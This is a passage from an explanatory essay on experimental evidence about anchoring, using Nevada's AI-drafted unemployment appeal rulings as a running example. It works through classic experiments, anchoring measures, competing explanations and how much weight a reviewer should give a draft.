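# How far pre-written drafts anchor reviewers' final judgments: the experimental evidence

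## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the movement of a person's judgment towards a number, answer or text they have already seen, which psychologists call the anchor. A reviewer who receives a finished draft decision can sign, change or reject it, but in each case they have seen someone else's answer before giving their own.

In 2026 Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation prepared to introduce a Google-run tool that drafts rulings on appeals over unemployment benefits. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reviews the documents and hearing evidence, checks the relevant law and produces a ruling. A referee, the state employee who hears the appeal, must then sign off on it. Officials expect drafting to take five minutes and review another 10 to 30. Without the tool,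 a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The department's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) stresses that referees keep full authority over the decision. State senator Skip Daly worries that people will get used to the tool and then comfortable with it.

Knowing who has authority to change the draft doesn't tell us how different the decision would have been had the draft said something else, and neither does a single signed ruling. The referee may have signed because the draft was right and the file alone would have led to the same decision, or because reading the draft made its outcome look right. The tool's accuracy target has the same problem. Google's contract set the target at nine in ten rulings deemed correct by state workers, but if those workers read each ruling before making up their own minds, anchoring may partly explain their agreement. Measuring the effect requires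 giving comparable people different anchors and comparing their decisions. Experiments on anchoring do this, mostly with anchors far simpler than a draft.

### The experiments of 1974

The best-known of these experiments used a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun the wheel in front of participants before each question, which asked them to estimate a percentage, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got 10 and 45 percent in the group that got 65. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

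The 1974 article mentions only a wheel. Kahneman's later account, as summarised in the study guide LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, adds that the two psychologists had rigged it to stop only at 10 or 65, which gave them two groups that answered the same question after seeing different anchors. Because the wheel appeared random, participants who believed in the spin had no reason to think its number carried information about the United Nations. By contrast, someone who hears the question "Was Elvis older or younger than 75 when he died?" may suppose that the questioner picked 75 for a reason, as Collins (2025) points out in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*.

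In the other experiment, nobody supplied an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median estimate of 512. The correct answer is 40,320, about 18 times the higher median. In five seconds, the students could do a few steps of multiplication at most, and the first three numbers give 336 in descending order but only 6 in ascending order. Tversky and Kahneman think the students extrapolated from a partial result like these, but not nearly far enough, so a person's own unfinished work can also be an anchor.

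The article also extends the idea to choices between bets, on weaker evidence. In one study it reports, people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time, or on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. Most preferred the first bet, although it wins 48 percent of the time and the second wins 50. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people started from the 90 percent and adjusted down too little. That may be so, but the study did not test this interpretation, because it did not present the same bet with different starting numbers.

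*Anchoring effect*, a survey of the field by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that most later studies kept the wheel study's two questions, which asked people to compare a quantity with the anchor and then estimate it. Some researchers instead placed the anchor in ordinary working material, which is closer to a draft. In one such study, real-estate agents valued a house from a ten-page booklet that listed it at $83,900 for some agents and $65,900 for others, and their valuations moved towards the price they saw.

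In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman described people who start from a value and adjust it too little, and called the result anchoring. This can make the term seem to include that explanation. Mussweiler and colleagues insist that it describes only the direction in which judgments move. There are several competing explanations for why they move.

### Two measures

A gap of 20 percentage points between two groups is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the anchors were. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, supplied the usual remedy, the anchoring index:

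anchoring index = (median of high-anchor group − median of low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36, so the groups' medians differed by a little over a third of the distance between the anchors. An index of 0 would mean that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the medians were as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if everyone had repeated the number on the wheel.

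The index depends on where the experimenter puts the anchors. If the groups had given the same medians of 25 and 45 after anchors of 10 and 95, the index would have dropped to 0.24. Jacowitz and Kahneman therefore based the anchors on the estimates people give without one. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that reconstructs classic experiments, reports that 53 of 156 students at Berkeley estimated 15 quantities with no anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers became the low and high anchors for the other 103 students, whose estimates shifted towards the anchors on all 15 quantities.

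*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives a rough human baseline of about 0.49 on the index. The study itself tested a language model, whose results fell at both ends of the scale. On general-knowledge questions, the model gave the answer it knew (an index of 0), and on invented quantities it roughly repeated the anchor (0.90 to 1.01). People mostly fall in between because they tend to know something about the question but not enough to be sure of the answer.

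Two anchored groups give no hint of what people would have said with no anchor. A variant of the index compares one anchored group with a control group that saw none:

one-anchor index = (median of anchored group − median of control group) / (anchor − median of control group)

This version suits drafts because an office can have some referees write from the file alone while others review a draft. However, it requires people to be able to answer unaided. In *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China*, respondents to a preliminary survey found it so hard to estimate how common foodborne diseases were that the researchers replaced the control group's median with an official figure. The index can then reflect ignorance about the diseases as well as anchoring.

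Weight of advice follows a single person through two estimates. The person gives a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a referee has to decide how many months to bar a claimant from benefits for hiding some earnings. After reading the file, the referee settles on 12, then sees a draft ruling of 20 and signs a ruling of 17. The referee has moved 5 of the 8 months from the first estimate to the draft, so the weight of advice is 5/8, or 0.63. Staying at 12 would give 0, and adopting the draft's 20 would give 1. A referee who reacted against the draft by going down to 10 would score −0.25.

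Researchers often clip such out-of-range values to 0 or 1, which can mask the true size of the effect, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that the formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, so a referee who already had 20 in mind gets no score.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled results from 17,296 people and found that they moved an average of 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an older warning that a mean near 0.3 may conceal a mixture of strategies. Ten referees would produce a mean of 0.3 if each moved three tenths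 of the way to the draft, or if three adopted it whole and seven ignored it. The difference matters to an agency that wants to know whether its referees still read the files.

Weight of advice is calculated like the one-anchor index, but with the person's own first estimate in place of the control group's median. The anchoring index compares groups, so nobody needs to have formed an opinion beforehand. Weight of advice needs a first estimate, which many reviewers never form because they see the draft as soon as they open the file. An experimenter can ask for an estimate before showing the draft, but this changes the task, because the reviewer then has their own number to defend. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring on one's own first estimate as a possible reason for ignoring advice. A low weight of advice may therefore also reflect anchoring, but on the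 person's own estimate. Rosbach and colleagues separated the two estimates by two weeks. Their 28 pathology experts judged the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first unaided and then with an AI's estimate on view.

Both measures also require a numerical judgment, but an appeal often comes down to whether the claimant gets benefits. For such decisions, the natural comparison is between the share of referees who grant benefits when the draft grants them and the share who do so when a draft on the same file refuses. Results for numbers may not carry over to these choices. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found large effects on judgments of risk, but treatment choices did not differ between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups.

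Neither measure shows whether the movement was a mistake. The draft brought the referee closer to the right bar for the claimant if that bar was 18 months, but made the referee's judgment worse if it was 12 months, and the weight of advice is 0.63 in either case.

### Defaults, advice and automation bias

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to run together with anchoring, and the referee with the 20-month draft can keep them apart.

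A default is what happens if nobody acts. If the agency's rules let a draft take effect after 30 days unless the referee objected, a referee on holiday could impose a 20-month bar without reading the draft or forming a judgment about it. Nevada's process has no such rule, since each ruling needs a signature, but the effort of changing a draft can have a similar effect. Where approval takes one click and a change takes an hour of writing, a tired referee may sign for 20 months while still thinking that 12 is right. A study that looks only at signed rulings would count this as anchoring, even though the referee's opinion didn't change.

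Advice is information that someone offers to help another person reach the right answer. A careful colleague's draft is advice, unlike the number from the wheel. A referee who moves from 12 months to 17 because the colleague cited a rule the referee had overlooked has learned something. A draft can easily be advice and also cause anchoring, because "advice" describes the anchor and its source, while "anchoring" describes its effect on the judgment.

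Automation bias occurs when a person makes a mistake by relying on a machine. Rosbach and colleagues distinguish two forms. In a commission error, the person adopts a wrong output without checking it. For example, a referee signs an AI draft stating that the claimant hid earnings, although a payslip in the file shows otherwise. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as a missed deadline that the AI draft leaves out. The same mistakes made after reading a human clerk's draft would not be automation bias.

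Researchers differ in how they use "anchoring" and "automation bias", and Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's output as a facet of automation bias. Their results are a reason to keep the terms separate. The experts anchored considerably on the AI's estimates, which influenced their final figures nearly as much as their own first estimates did. Yet a wrong AI estimate overturned an initially correct judgment only about 7 percent of the time, and the experts performed better overall with the AI than without it.

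Researchers disagree about how to interpret shifts towards a draft. Some think people adjust too little from whatever they see first, so a draft influences their decisions even when it deserves no weight. Others think following a suggestion is often reasonable, because suggestions tend to carry information and checking them takes effort. Still others think people give suggestions too little weight and would often decide better if they moved further towards them.

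## The view that people adjust too little from what they see first

On this view, a referee who reads a draft ruling before deciding has already lost some independence, however carefully they then read the file. The argument has four steps:

1. The first answer a reviewer sees becomes the starting point for their own answer, or fills their mind with evidence that supports it.
2. Getting away from that answer takes effort, and people tend to stop before they have gone far enough.
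3. People do not notice how much the first answer has influenced them, so they cannot correct for it.
4. A reviewer's signature on a draft therefore does not show that the reviewer judged the case independently.

Step 1 of the argument contains two rival explanations of anchoring, insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility. A third, scale distortion, fits the argument less well because it holds that anchors change the numbers people give without changing what they believe. Studies have found results that contradict each explanation.

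### Insufficient adjustment

Later researchers spelled out the steps of the adjustment Tversky and Kahneman had in mind. Suppose someone is asked what year George Washington became president. They don't know, but they remember that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776 and that Washington took office later. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe what follows as a loop. The person checks whether 1776 is plausible, decides that it isn't and adds a few years. If the new figure, say 1779, still seems too early, they add a few more. They stop at the first figure that seems plausible and give it as their answer.

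People tend to adjust too little because they stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Suppose someone doesn't know that Washington became president in 1789, but finds any year from 1783 to 1800 plausible. They will stop at about 1783 if they count up from 1776, and at about 1800 if they count down from 1820.

The psychologists Epley and Gilovich looked for this process in questions where people supply their own anchor. Besides the Washington question, they asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, which people can estimate by adjusting down from the familiar 212 °F. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), people who described how they reached their answers mentioned adjustment only when the anchor was their own. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) found that these adjustments tend to be too small. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment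 Heuristic* (2006) tested whether this happens because people stop at the first plausible value, which would put their estimates in the half of the plausible range nearer the anchor. The estimates did fall there, but only when people had supplied the anchor themselves.

A reviewer, however, gets the draft from someone else, and in that case the evidence seemed to count against adjustment. If adjusting takes effort, people with a reason to be accurate should adjust further. In Epley and Gilovich's studies, they did so from anchors they came up with themselves but not from anchors the experimenter gave them. Many researchers concluded that people do not adjust from given anchors at all.

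Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offered another explanation. A person who starts from 1776 knows that the answer is later, but a person asked to compare the length of the Mississippi with 1,200 miles may not know whether the river is longer or shorter. If they guess that it is longer, settle on 1,400 miles and then learn that they will be paid for accuracy, they may worry that they have already gone too far.

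To test this view, Simmons and colleagues gave 249 students ten questions with anchors. They offered some students a chance to win $100 for the most accurate answers, and told some whether each true figure lay above or below the anchor. The prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions among students who knew the direction, but made no difference among those who did not.

The same reversal appeared with anchors that people supplied themselves. Simmons and colleagues asked some people for the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human and others for the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups could start from normal human temperature, but only the first could be sure whether the answer was higher or lower. When the researchers then offered a prize and a chance to revise, the first group moved further from normal human temperature and the bobcat group moved back towards it.

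Effort moves people away from a draft when they can tell in which direction it is wrong, but they often can't tell when the draft is plausible. For example, a referee who has moved from the draft's 20 months to 17 may not know whether 20 was too long or too short. If the referee then takes extra care because the case is important, they may go back up to 18. If the draft had proposed an absurd 200 months, the same care would have moved the referee further away from it.

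Röseler and colleagues tested a different consequence of the theory, that if people move away from an anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it. In one of their four studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing figures of about half or twice the true length. A time limit cut the median time on the task from 266 seconds to 124. High anchors produced longer estimates than low ones, by an average of 1,629 km in the hurried group and 1,507 km in the other, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Across the four studies, with 898 participants, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02.

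Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current model is wrong, and that people do not simply move in one direction until they stop. This goes slightly beyond their results, because hurried people may have taken faster steps rather than fewer. The experimenters also supplied every anchor, so the studies did not test questions like the Washington one. Röseler and colleagues also cite a price negotiation experiment in which participants reported each step and did move in one direction, by smaller and smaller amounts. They propose keeping the idea of adjustment but letting people go back and forth, which would also fit the bobcat result.

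Other support for the theory has weakened too. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists two attempts to replicate *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*. One failed, and the other had mixed results, confirming anchoring but casting doubt on the factors that were supposed to strengthen or weaken it, such as how much a person enjoys thinking. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, Teovanović presents differences between people as evidence for insufficient adjustment. But such evidence requires a good measure of each person's susceptibility to anchoring, and Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) found in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* that most tasks do not provide one. An agency using these tasks to identify anchor-prone referees would have the same problem.

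### Selective accessibility

The $83,900 listing price that swayed some real-estate agents is a problem for any theory of adjustment. The price was believable for that house, so the agents had no reason to reject it, and people who find an anchor acceptable have no reason to adjust away from it.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, examined how people compare something with an anchor. People who are asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles test the possibility that it is 3,000 miles long. They look for facts that would fit, such as that the river runs most of the way from the northern border of the United States to the southern one. Those facts are still fresh in their minds when they estimate the length, so the estimate comes out high. If the question had mentioned 200 miles, they might have thought only of the stretch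 through Louisiana.

On this account the number matters less than the facts it brings to mind, so an anchor should lose much of its influence when those facts have little bearing on the question. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students to compare one dimension of a landmark with a high or low anchor, for example whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. Half then estimated the same dimension, and half estimated a different one, such as the gate's width. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations for the same dimension and 0.24 for a different one, though each of the four groups had only eight students.

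The theory also predicts that people will recognise facts matching the anchor faster and recall them more easily. To test recognition, Mussweiler and Strack asked one group whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, and another group whether it cost more or less than 20,000. Participants then had to decide as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words. Mussweiler and colleagues report that those who had considered the high price were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and those who had considered the low price were quicker with words such as "VW". Mussweiler and Strack had also reported in 1999 that people gave their estimates faster if they'd had plenty of time for the comparison beforehand, which fits the idea that they had already gathered facts while making it.

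The car study appeared in *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* (2000). In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (2019), Harris, Blower and colleagues tried to reproduce the study's key result in four experiments and did not find it. A fifth experiment, which used a different method, also found no sign of selective accessibility.

Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, came closer to testing recall. Participants compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. If a high anchor brings matching facts to mind, the examples should tend to be high too, but the anchor did not have this effect. Bahník and Strack had defended the theory in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016), arguing that a comparison should have no effect if it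 brings to mind only what the second question would have brought to mind anyway.

Röseler and colleagues consider selective accessibility falsified. Harris and colleagues are more cautious because they doubt whether the test they repeated follows from the theory. If it doesn't, their failed replications remove a well-known piece of support for the theory but don't show that it is false. My view is between these two. I think the theory could still be true, but the most direct evidence for it did not replicate.

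In these experiments, the person who considers 3,000 miles has to find matching facts in their own memory, whereas a draft ruling usually lists reasons for its conclusion. Suppose a draft bars a claimant for 20 months for hiding earnings, and cites two payslips and an unanswered letter. The referee looks for these in the file and finds them. The file also contains a note that the claimant phoned the office to report the job, but the draft omits it, and the referee has no particular reason to look for it.

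Selective accessibility predicts that this referee will later remember the payslips better than the phone call, and will find a long bar easier to justify. It also suggests that crossing out the 20 would help little, because the reasons would still be in the referee's mind. The failed replications don't settle whether this happens, because they concern the facts that a bare number calls to mind. A written draft can direct a reader to one side of a file even if bare numbers don't. But the experiments on cars and rivers can't establish that this happens, because that requires studies of people reviewing actual text.

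### Scale distortion

In *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring*, Frederick and Mochon (2012) proposed that an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their beliefs about the object. For example, a person might guess an object's weight after considering whether it weighs more or less than 5 pounds. According to the selective accessibility theory, the comparison brings light things to mind, which makes the object seem lighter. Under scale distortion, the object seems as heavy as before, but 20 pounds now seems like a lot next to 5, so the person gives a smaller number to express the same impression.

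The referee might believe that the claimant deserves a moderate penalty. Before reading the draft, the referee would have called 12 months moderate. After reading "20 months", the referee finds 12 lenient and 17 moderate. The draft hasn't changed the referee's opinion of the claimant, but the claimant loses benefits for five more months.

The two theories make different predictions when the anchor and the answer use different units. If the anchor changes people's beliefs, it should affect their answers in any unit, while if it distorts the scale, it should affect only answers on that scale. Frederick and Mochon found no anchoring when the units differed, which supports their scale distortion theory. Scale distortion could also explain why doctors studied by Brewer and colleagues gave different risk estimates after different anchors but chose the same treatments. If so, the numbers in a draft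 would bias the length of a penalty more than the decision whether to impose one.

Strack and Mussweiler's landmark study fits the scale-distortion theory poorly. Height and width are both measured in metres, so if an anchor had distorted people's sense of metres, an anchor for one should also have shifted estimates of the other, and it barely did. Bahník also disputed the theory in another 2021 paper, *Anchoring without scale distortion*. Distortion could still be one cause among several. Simmons and colleagues make a similar point about adjustment and selective accessibility, which can operate together. An anchor may bring facts consistent with it to mind while the person is also trying to adjust away from it.

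### Whether people notice the influence

Step 3 has some support from what people say about their own estimates. Simmons and colleagues showed 179 students an anchor of 10 million, asked them to estimate the population of Colorado, and then asked whether their estimate was more likely to be too high or too low. Among students who had not been told whether the true figure was above or below the anchor, only 31 percent thought they had stayed too close to it. For the distance between Detroit and Phoenix, the figure was 27 percent. Most of these students believed they had moved too far, the opposite of what they would need to believe to correct for anchoring. Some may have assumed that the researchers had chosen numbers near the truth. In a second experiment, students were told that the anchors were uninformative, and the share who thought they had stayed too close rose to about 40 percent for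 plausible anchors.

People can also overstate how much a number influenced them. In one study by Röseler and colleagues, 60 participants judged how many times the letter "b" appeared in a grid, sometimes after a hint such as "There are more than 15". Afterwards, 16 said they had followed the hints much or very strongly, but the hints had no detectable effect on the answers. A referee's assurance that the draft did or did not influence them is therefore weak evidence.

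Failing to notice an influence is different from failing to notice the anchor. Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, used larger samples to repeat two of the studies that had claimed numbers flashed too briefly for conscious perception could anchor judgments. Both replications failed. A referee sees the draft, so the argument about drafts doesn't depend on subliminal anchoring, only on the referee misjudging how much difference the draft made.

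### What remains without an agreed mechanism

The experiments that count against the theories often still find an anchoring effect. In the river study, both hurried and unhurried people gave much longer estimates after high anchors. In another of their studies, Röseler and colleagues asked 368 people three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's original questions, and the anchors shifted the answers to all three.

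This holds mainly for people who write down a number of their own. When Röseler and colleagues had people mark distances between cities on a line, high anchors led to lower estimates than low anchors. When people chose between two answers, as in the letter study, anchoring disappeared, although that study recruited only 60 of its planned 100 participants. A referee who decides how long a bar lasts is in much the same position as the people estimating rivers. One who decides only whether to grant benefits is closer to the people choosing between two answers, for whom there is less evidence.

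Step 4 holds whichever mechanism is at work. If referees who see a draft of 20 months sign longer bars than referees who see a draft of 8 months on the same file, their signatures do not show independent judgment. The choice of remedy, however, depends on the mechanism. If referees stop adjusting too soon, an agency might tell them in which direction its drafts tend to be wrong. If drafts crowd out contrary facts, the agency might list those facts alongside the draft. If the problem is the scale of months, the agency might ask how serious the conduct was before mentioning months. As long as the mechanism is uncertain, an agency has to test a remedy on reviewers instead of deriving it from theory.

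These experiments also cannot show on their own that referees adjust too little, because a draft prepared from the file, unlike a random number, may deserve much of the weight that referees give it.

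## The view that following a suggestion is often reasonable

Some researchers think that much of what others call anchoring is sensible. People move towards a suggestion because it tells them something, and they stop checking when further checking isn't worth the effort. A referee who would have chosen 12 months alone, but signs off on 17 after reading a draft that proposes 20, may be reasoning well.

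### What people infer from a stated number

One such explanation, conversational inference, comes from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people in a conversation normally cooperate and expect others to do the same. They expect a speaker to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to have evidence for it, and to be relevant and clear. Similarly, someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice suspected that these expectations are reasonable as well as habitual, because talking is only worthwhile if people mostly meet them, but he was not sure he could prove it.

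If listeners expect relevance, the mere mention of a number can be a hint, like the 75 in the question about Elvis's age.

Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, applied Grice's idea to psychology experiments, in which researchers often supply useless information on purpose. Participants don't know it is useless, so they try to use it. In one study Schwarz describes, people read the same description of a man from a group in which 30 percent were engineers. Those who believed a psychologist had written the description put the probability that he was an engineer at 76 percent, while those who believed a computer had drawn its sentences at random put it at 40 percent.

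People also consider whether a speaker has an interest in misleading them. Schwarz cites experiments in which leading questions about a car accident distorted people's memories when they came from the researcher, but not when they supposedly came from the defendant's lawyer. A referee might likewise give less weight to a proposed ruling from the employer's lawyer than to the same text from a colleague.

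Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, tested the idea on numerical estimates. They told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive, either $29.75 or $30, and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from a retailer, people put the cost an average of $4.70 below the precise price but $8.20 below the round one. When a computer program had supposedly averaged the prices at three shops, the gaps were $8.10 for the precise price and $7.60 for the round one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and Schwarz think people see a reason behind a retailer's choice to state $29.75 but no such intention in a program's output. Their earlier article, *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012), reports that people also have more confidence in estimates that use finer units.

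A second study shows inference more clearly. Students learned that the basketball player ranked fifth in the league for shooting made about 50 percent of his shots, and then estimated the figure for the player ranked 108th. Their average estimate was about 33 percent, against 42 percent among students who had heard nothing about the fifth player. Hearing the 50 percent figure moved estimates further from it, which is the opposite of anchoring. Students who know that one of the best players makes only half his shots can infer that a much lower-ranked player makes far fewer.

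Zhang and Schwarz do not claim that inference explains all anchoring. They note that smaller effects occur when nothing in the conversation connects the number to the question, and even when the number is implausible. Numbers that people know to be arbitrary are therefore an important test of this explanation.

The DVD study may not show that a precise figure in an AI draft influences referees less than the same figure from a colleague, because the program in that study only reported an average. A drafting tool writes out reasons in full sentences, and a referee may read them as if a person had chosen each one.

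In *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation* (2004), Schwarz concludes that experiments overstate how common errors of judgment are in natural settings, because researchers present irrelevant information as if it were relevant. That is a fair criticism of studies that use irrelevant numbers, but it doesn't show that every draft deserves trust. Relying on a colleague's draft helps a referee learn when the colleague is careful, but it also makes the referee more likely to adopt a careless colleague's mistakes.

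### When it pays to stop adjusting

Conversational inference gives people a reason to start from a suggestion, and Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, offer a reason to stop adjusting while still close to it. They call a way of thinking resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort.

In their model, a person starts at the anchor and considers a small random change. If the new figure is more plausible, the person adopts it. If it is less plausible, the person adopts it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the old figure. After enough steps, the anchor would no longer matter. But each step takes time, so the best number of steps is the one that minimises the expected error plus a penalty for the time taken.

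On average, the estimate after t steps is roughly:

estimate = r^t × anchor + (1 − r^t) × estimate with unlimited time

Here r is the share of the remaining distance left after each step. Suppose r is 0.5, the draft says 20 months, and the referee would settle on 12 with unlimited time. The average estimate is 16 after one step, then 14, 13 and 12.5. Now suppose the referee values the time for one step as much as avoiding 0.75 months of error. The first three steps remove 4, 2 and 1 months of error, so they are worth taking. The fourth would remove only half a month, so the referee stops at 13, still a month too close to the draft. If errors mattered twice as much, the referee would take the fourth step too and stop at 12.5, but some bias would remain as long as the referee's time had any value.

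Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, had already proposed this idea, and the 2017 article applies it to ten findings about anchoring. With two parameters fitted to the data, the model gives an average anchoring index of 0.53 for Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15 quantities, close to the 0.48 that people showed. Like Simmons and colleagues' account, the model explains why a prize for accuracy does little to reduce anchoring when people can't tell which way to adjust.

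The model fits other results less well. It matches the experiment in which Simmons and colleagues told some students the direction of the true figure only if the prize is assumed to raise the number of steps from 5 to 1,000. Even then, it predicted that the prize would cut anchoring by 42 percent, but the actual cut was 8 percent. In a companion article, *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2017), Lieder and colleagues report that people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was costly. But Röseler and colleagues found almost no link between time pressure and anchoring. I think the model shows that a sensible person could end up with a bias towards the anchor, but not that people actually choose sensibly when to stop adjusting.

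The referee saves time by stopping early, but an error mostly harms the claimant. Stopping at 13 months may be the best policy for a referee with a long queue of files and still be too early for the claimant.

### How much weight a good draft deserves

In the resource-rational model, the referee's bias towards the draft is a price worth paying for saved time. But a draft can also improve the referee's estimate. To calculate how much weight it deserves, suppose there is a right length for the bar, and that both the referee and the draft miss it by random amounts that average out to zero. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The final estimate is then most accurate with this weight of advice:

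weight on draft = own error variance / (own error variance + draft's error variance)

Variance is the average squared error. If the referee's typical error is 4 months and the draft's is 2, the variances are 16 and 4, and the best weight on the draft is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces this method to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 looked for the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For a weight w on the draft, that variance is (1 − w)² × 16 + w² × 4, and the typical error is its square root. The table applies this to a referee whose own estimate is 12 months and who sees a draft of 20.

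| Weight on draft | Final figure (months) | Typical error (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 18.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 |

A reviewer who gives this draft a weight of 0.6 follows it too little, and is no more accurate than someone who signs it unread. The referee who moved from 12 months to 17, a weight of 0.63, also moved too little, since the best figure was 18.4. A warning that reduced the draft's influence would make the referee's decisions worse, though someone who saw only the five-month shift might call it strong anchoring and recommend one.

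### Collins on trusting good suggestions

In October 2025, Collins applied this reasoning to a study of AI advice in which participants followed wrong suggestions after the experimenters had overstated the AI's accuracy. In his view, the participants had good reason to trust the AI, and the fact that the advice was wrong did not by itself make their behaviour biased. To call it biased, researchers would need to work out what a person with the same information should have done.

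I think Collins is right about this. A referee who signs a wrong draft from a source that is usually right has made an error but may have followed the best available policy. Counting only the wrong drafts that referees sign makes any reliance look bad, and counting only the right ones would have the opposite effect.

Collins also makes the stronger claim that people usually adjust good suggestions too much. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people made forecasts with the help of a statistical model. Among those who chose to use the model, people who could move each forecast by up to 10 points did about as well as the model alone, while those who could change 10 of the forecasts increased the error.

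Collins also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This is weaker support for his claim, because the shortfall suggests that people followed the AI too little when it was better and too much when they were better themselves. He argues that the AI is better in most statistical tasks, and his claim is most convincing there. An unemployment appeal is different because it can depend on whether a witness is credible or what a rule means.

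### Objections to the argument

The formula assumes that the referee's errors are independent of the draft's, but both often come from the same file. A wrong date on a payslip, for example, can lead to the same error in the draft and in the referee's judgment. According to *Forecast combinations*, combining estimates brings little benefit when they rest on overlapping information.

Shared errors can sometimes mean that the referee should follow the draft more, however. If the correlation between the errors in the example were 0.5, the best weight on the draft would rise from 0.8 to 1, because the referee's own estimate would add nothing. Agreement between the referee and the draft would also be less reassuring, since both could have made the same mistake.

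The referee may not know how accurate the draft is either. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* compares a weighted average with two simpler strategies, taking the plain average and choosing one of the two estimates. The weighted average is best if people know exactly how their accuracy compares with the adviser's, but not always if they misjudge it. If the referee in the example mixes up the two typical errors and gives the draft a weight of 0.2, the typical error of the final figure is 3.2 months, compared with 2.2 for a plain average. Referees may struggle to do better than guess at their relative accuracy, because they seldom learn what the right bar was.

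Even an accurate track record only describes drafts in general. If the referee finds a note in the file that the claimant phoned to report the job, and the draft overlooks it, the usual accuracy of drafts is no reason to move 80 percent of the way towards this one's figure. Collins likewise points out that people often have information the AI lacks, and that getting them to use it is a promising way to improve joint decisions. The referee should therefore use the formula only after checking the draft and finding nothing wrong.

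A further objection applies even if referees choose the perfect weight. An agency may want a second opinion from its referees rather than the most accurate single figure. Suppose a referee thinks 12 months is right and the draft figure is 20. If the referee reports 12, the agency can see the eight-month gap and know that someone should look at the file again. If the referee follows the formula and signs 18.4, the figure is probably better, but the gap shrinks to 1.6 months and the file looks routine.

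Mistakes can also spread when many referees use the same tool. Suppose its drafts propose bars that are two months too long for part-time workers. Referees who give the drafts a weight of 0.8 will add 1.6 months to these workers' bars throughout the state, however well they judge each case themselves. Referees working alone would make larger errors on average, but those errors would be less likely to fall on the same group. An agency could keep both benefits by recording the referee's own figure before showing the draft and combining the two afterwards, though this would use up some of the time the draft was meant to save.

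## The view that people give suggestions too little weight

Some researchers worry instead that people hold on to their own opinions too tightly. A referee might settle on 12 months, read a draft that says 20 and sign 14, although the draft is at least as likely to be right. On this view, an agency that pays for good advice or software loses much of the benefit.

### Estimating before and after advice

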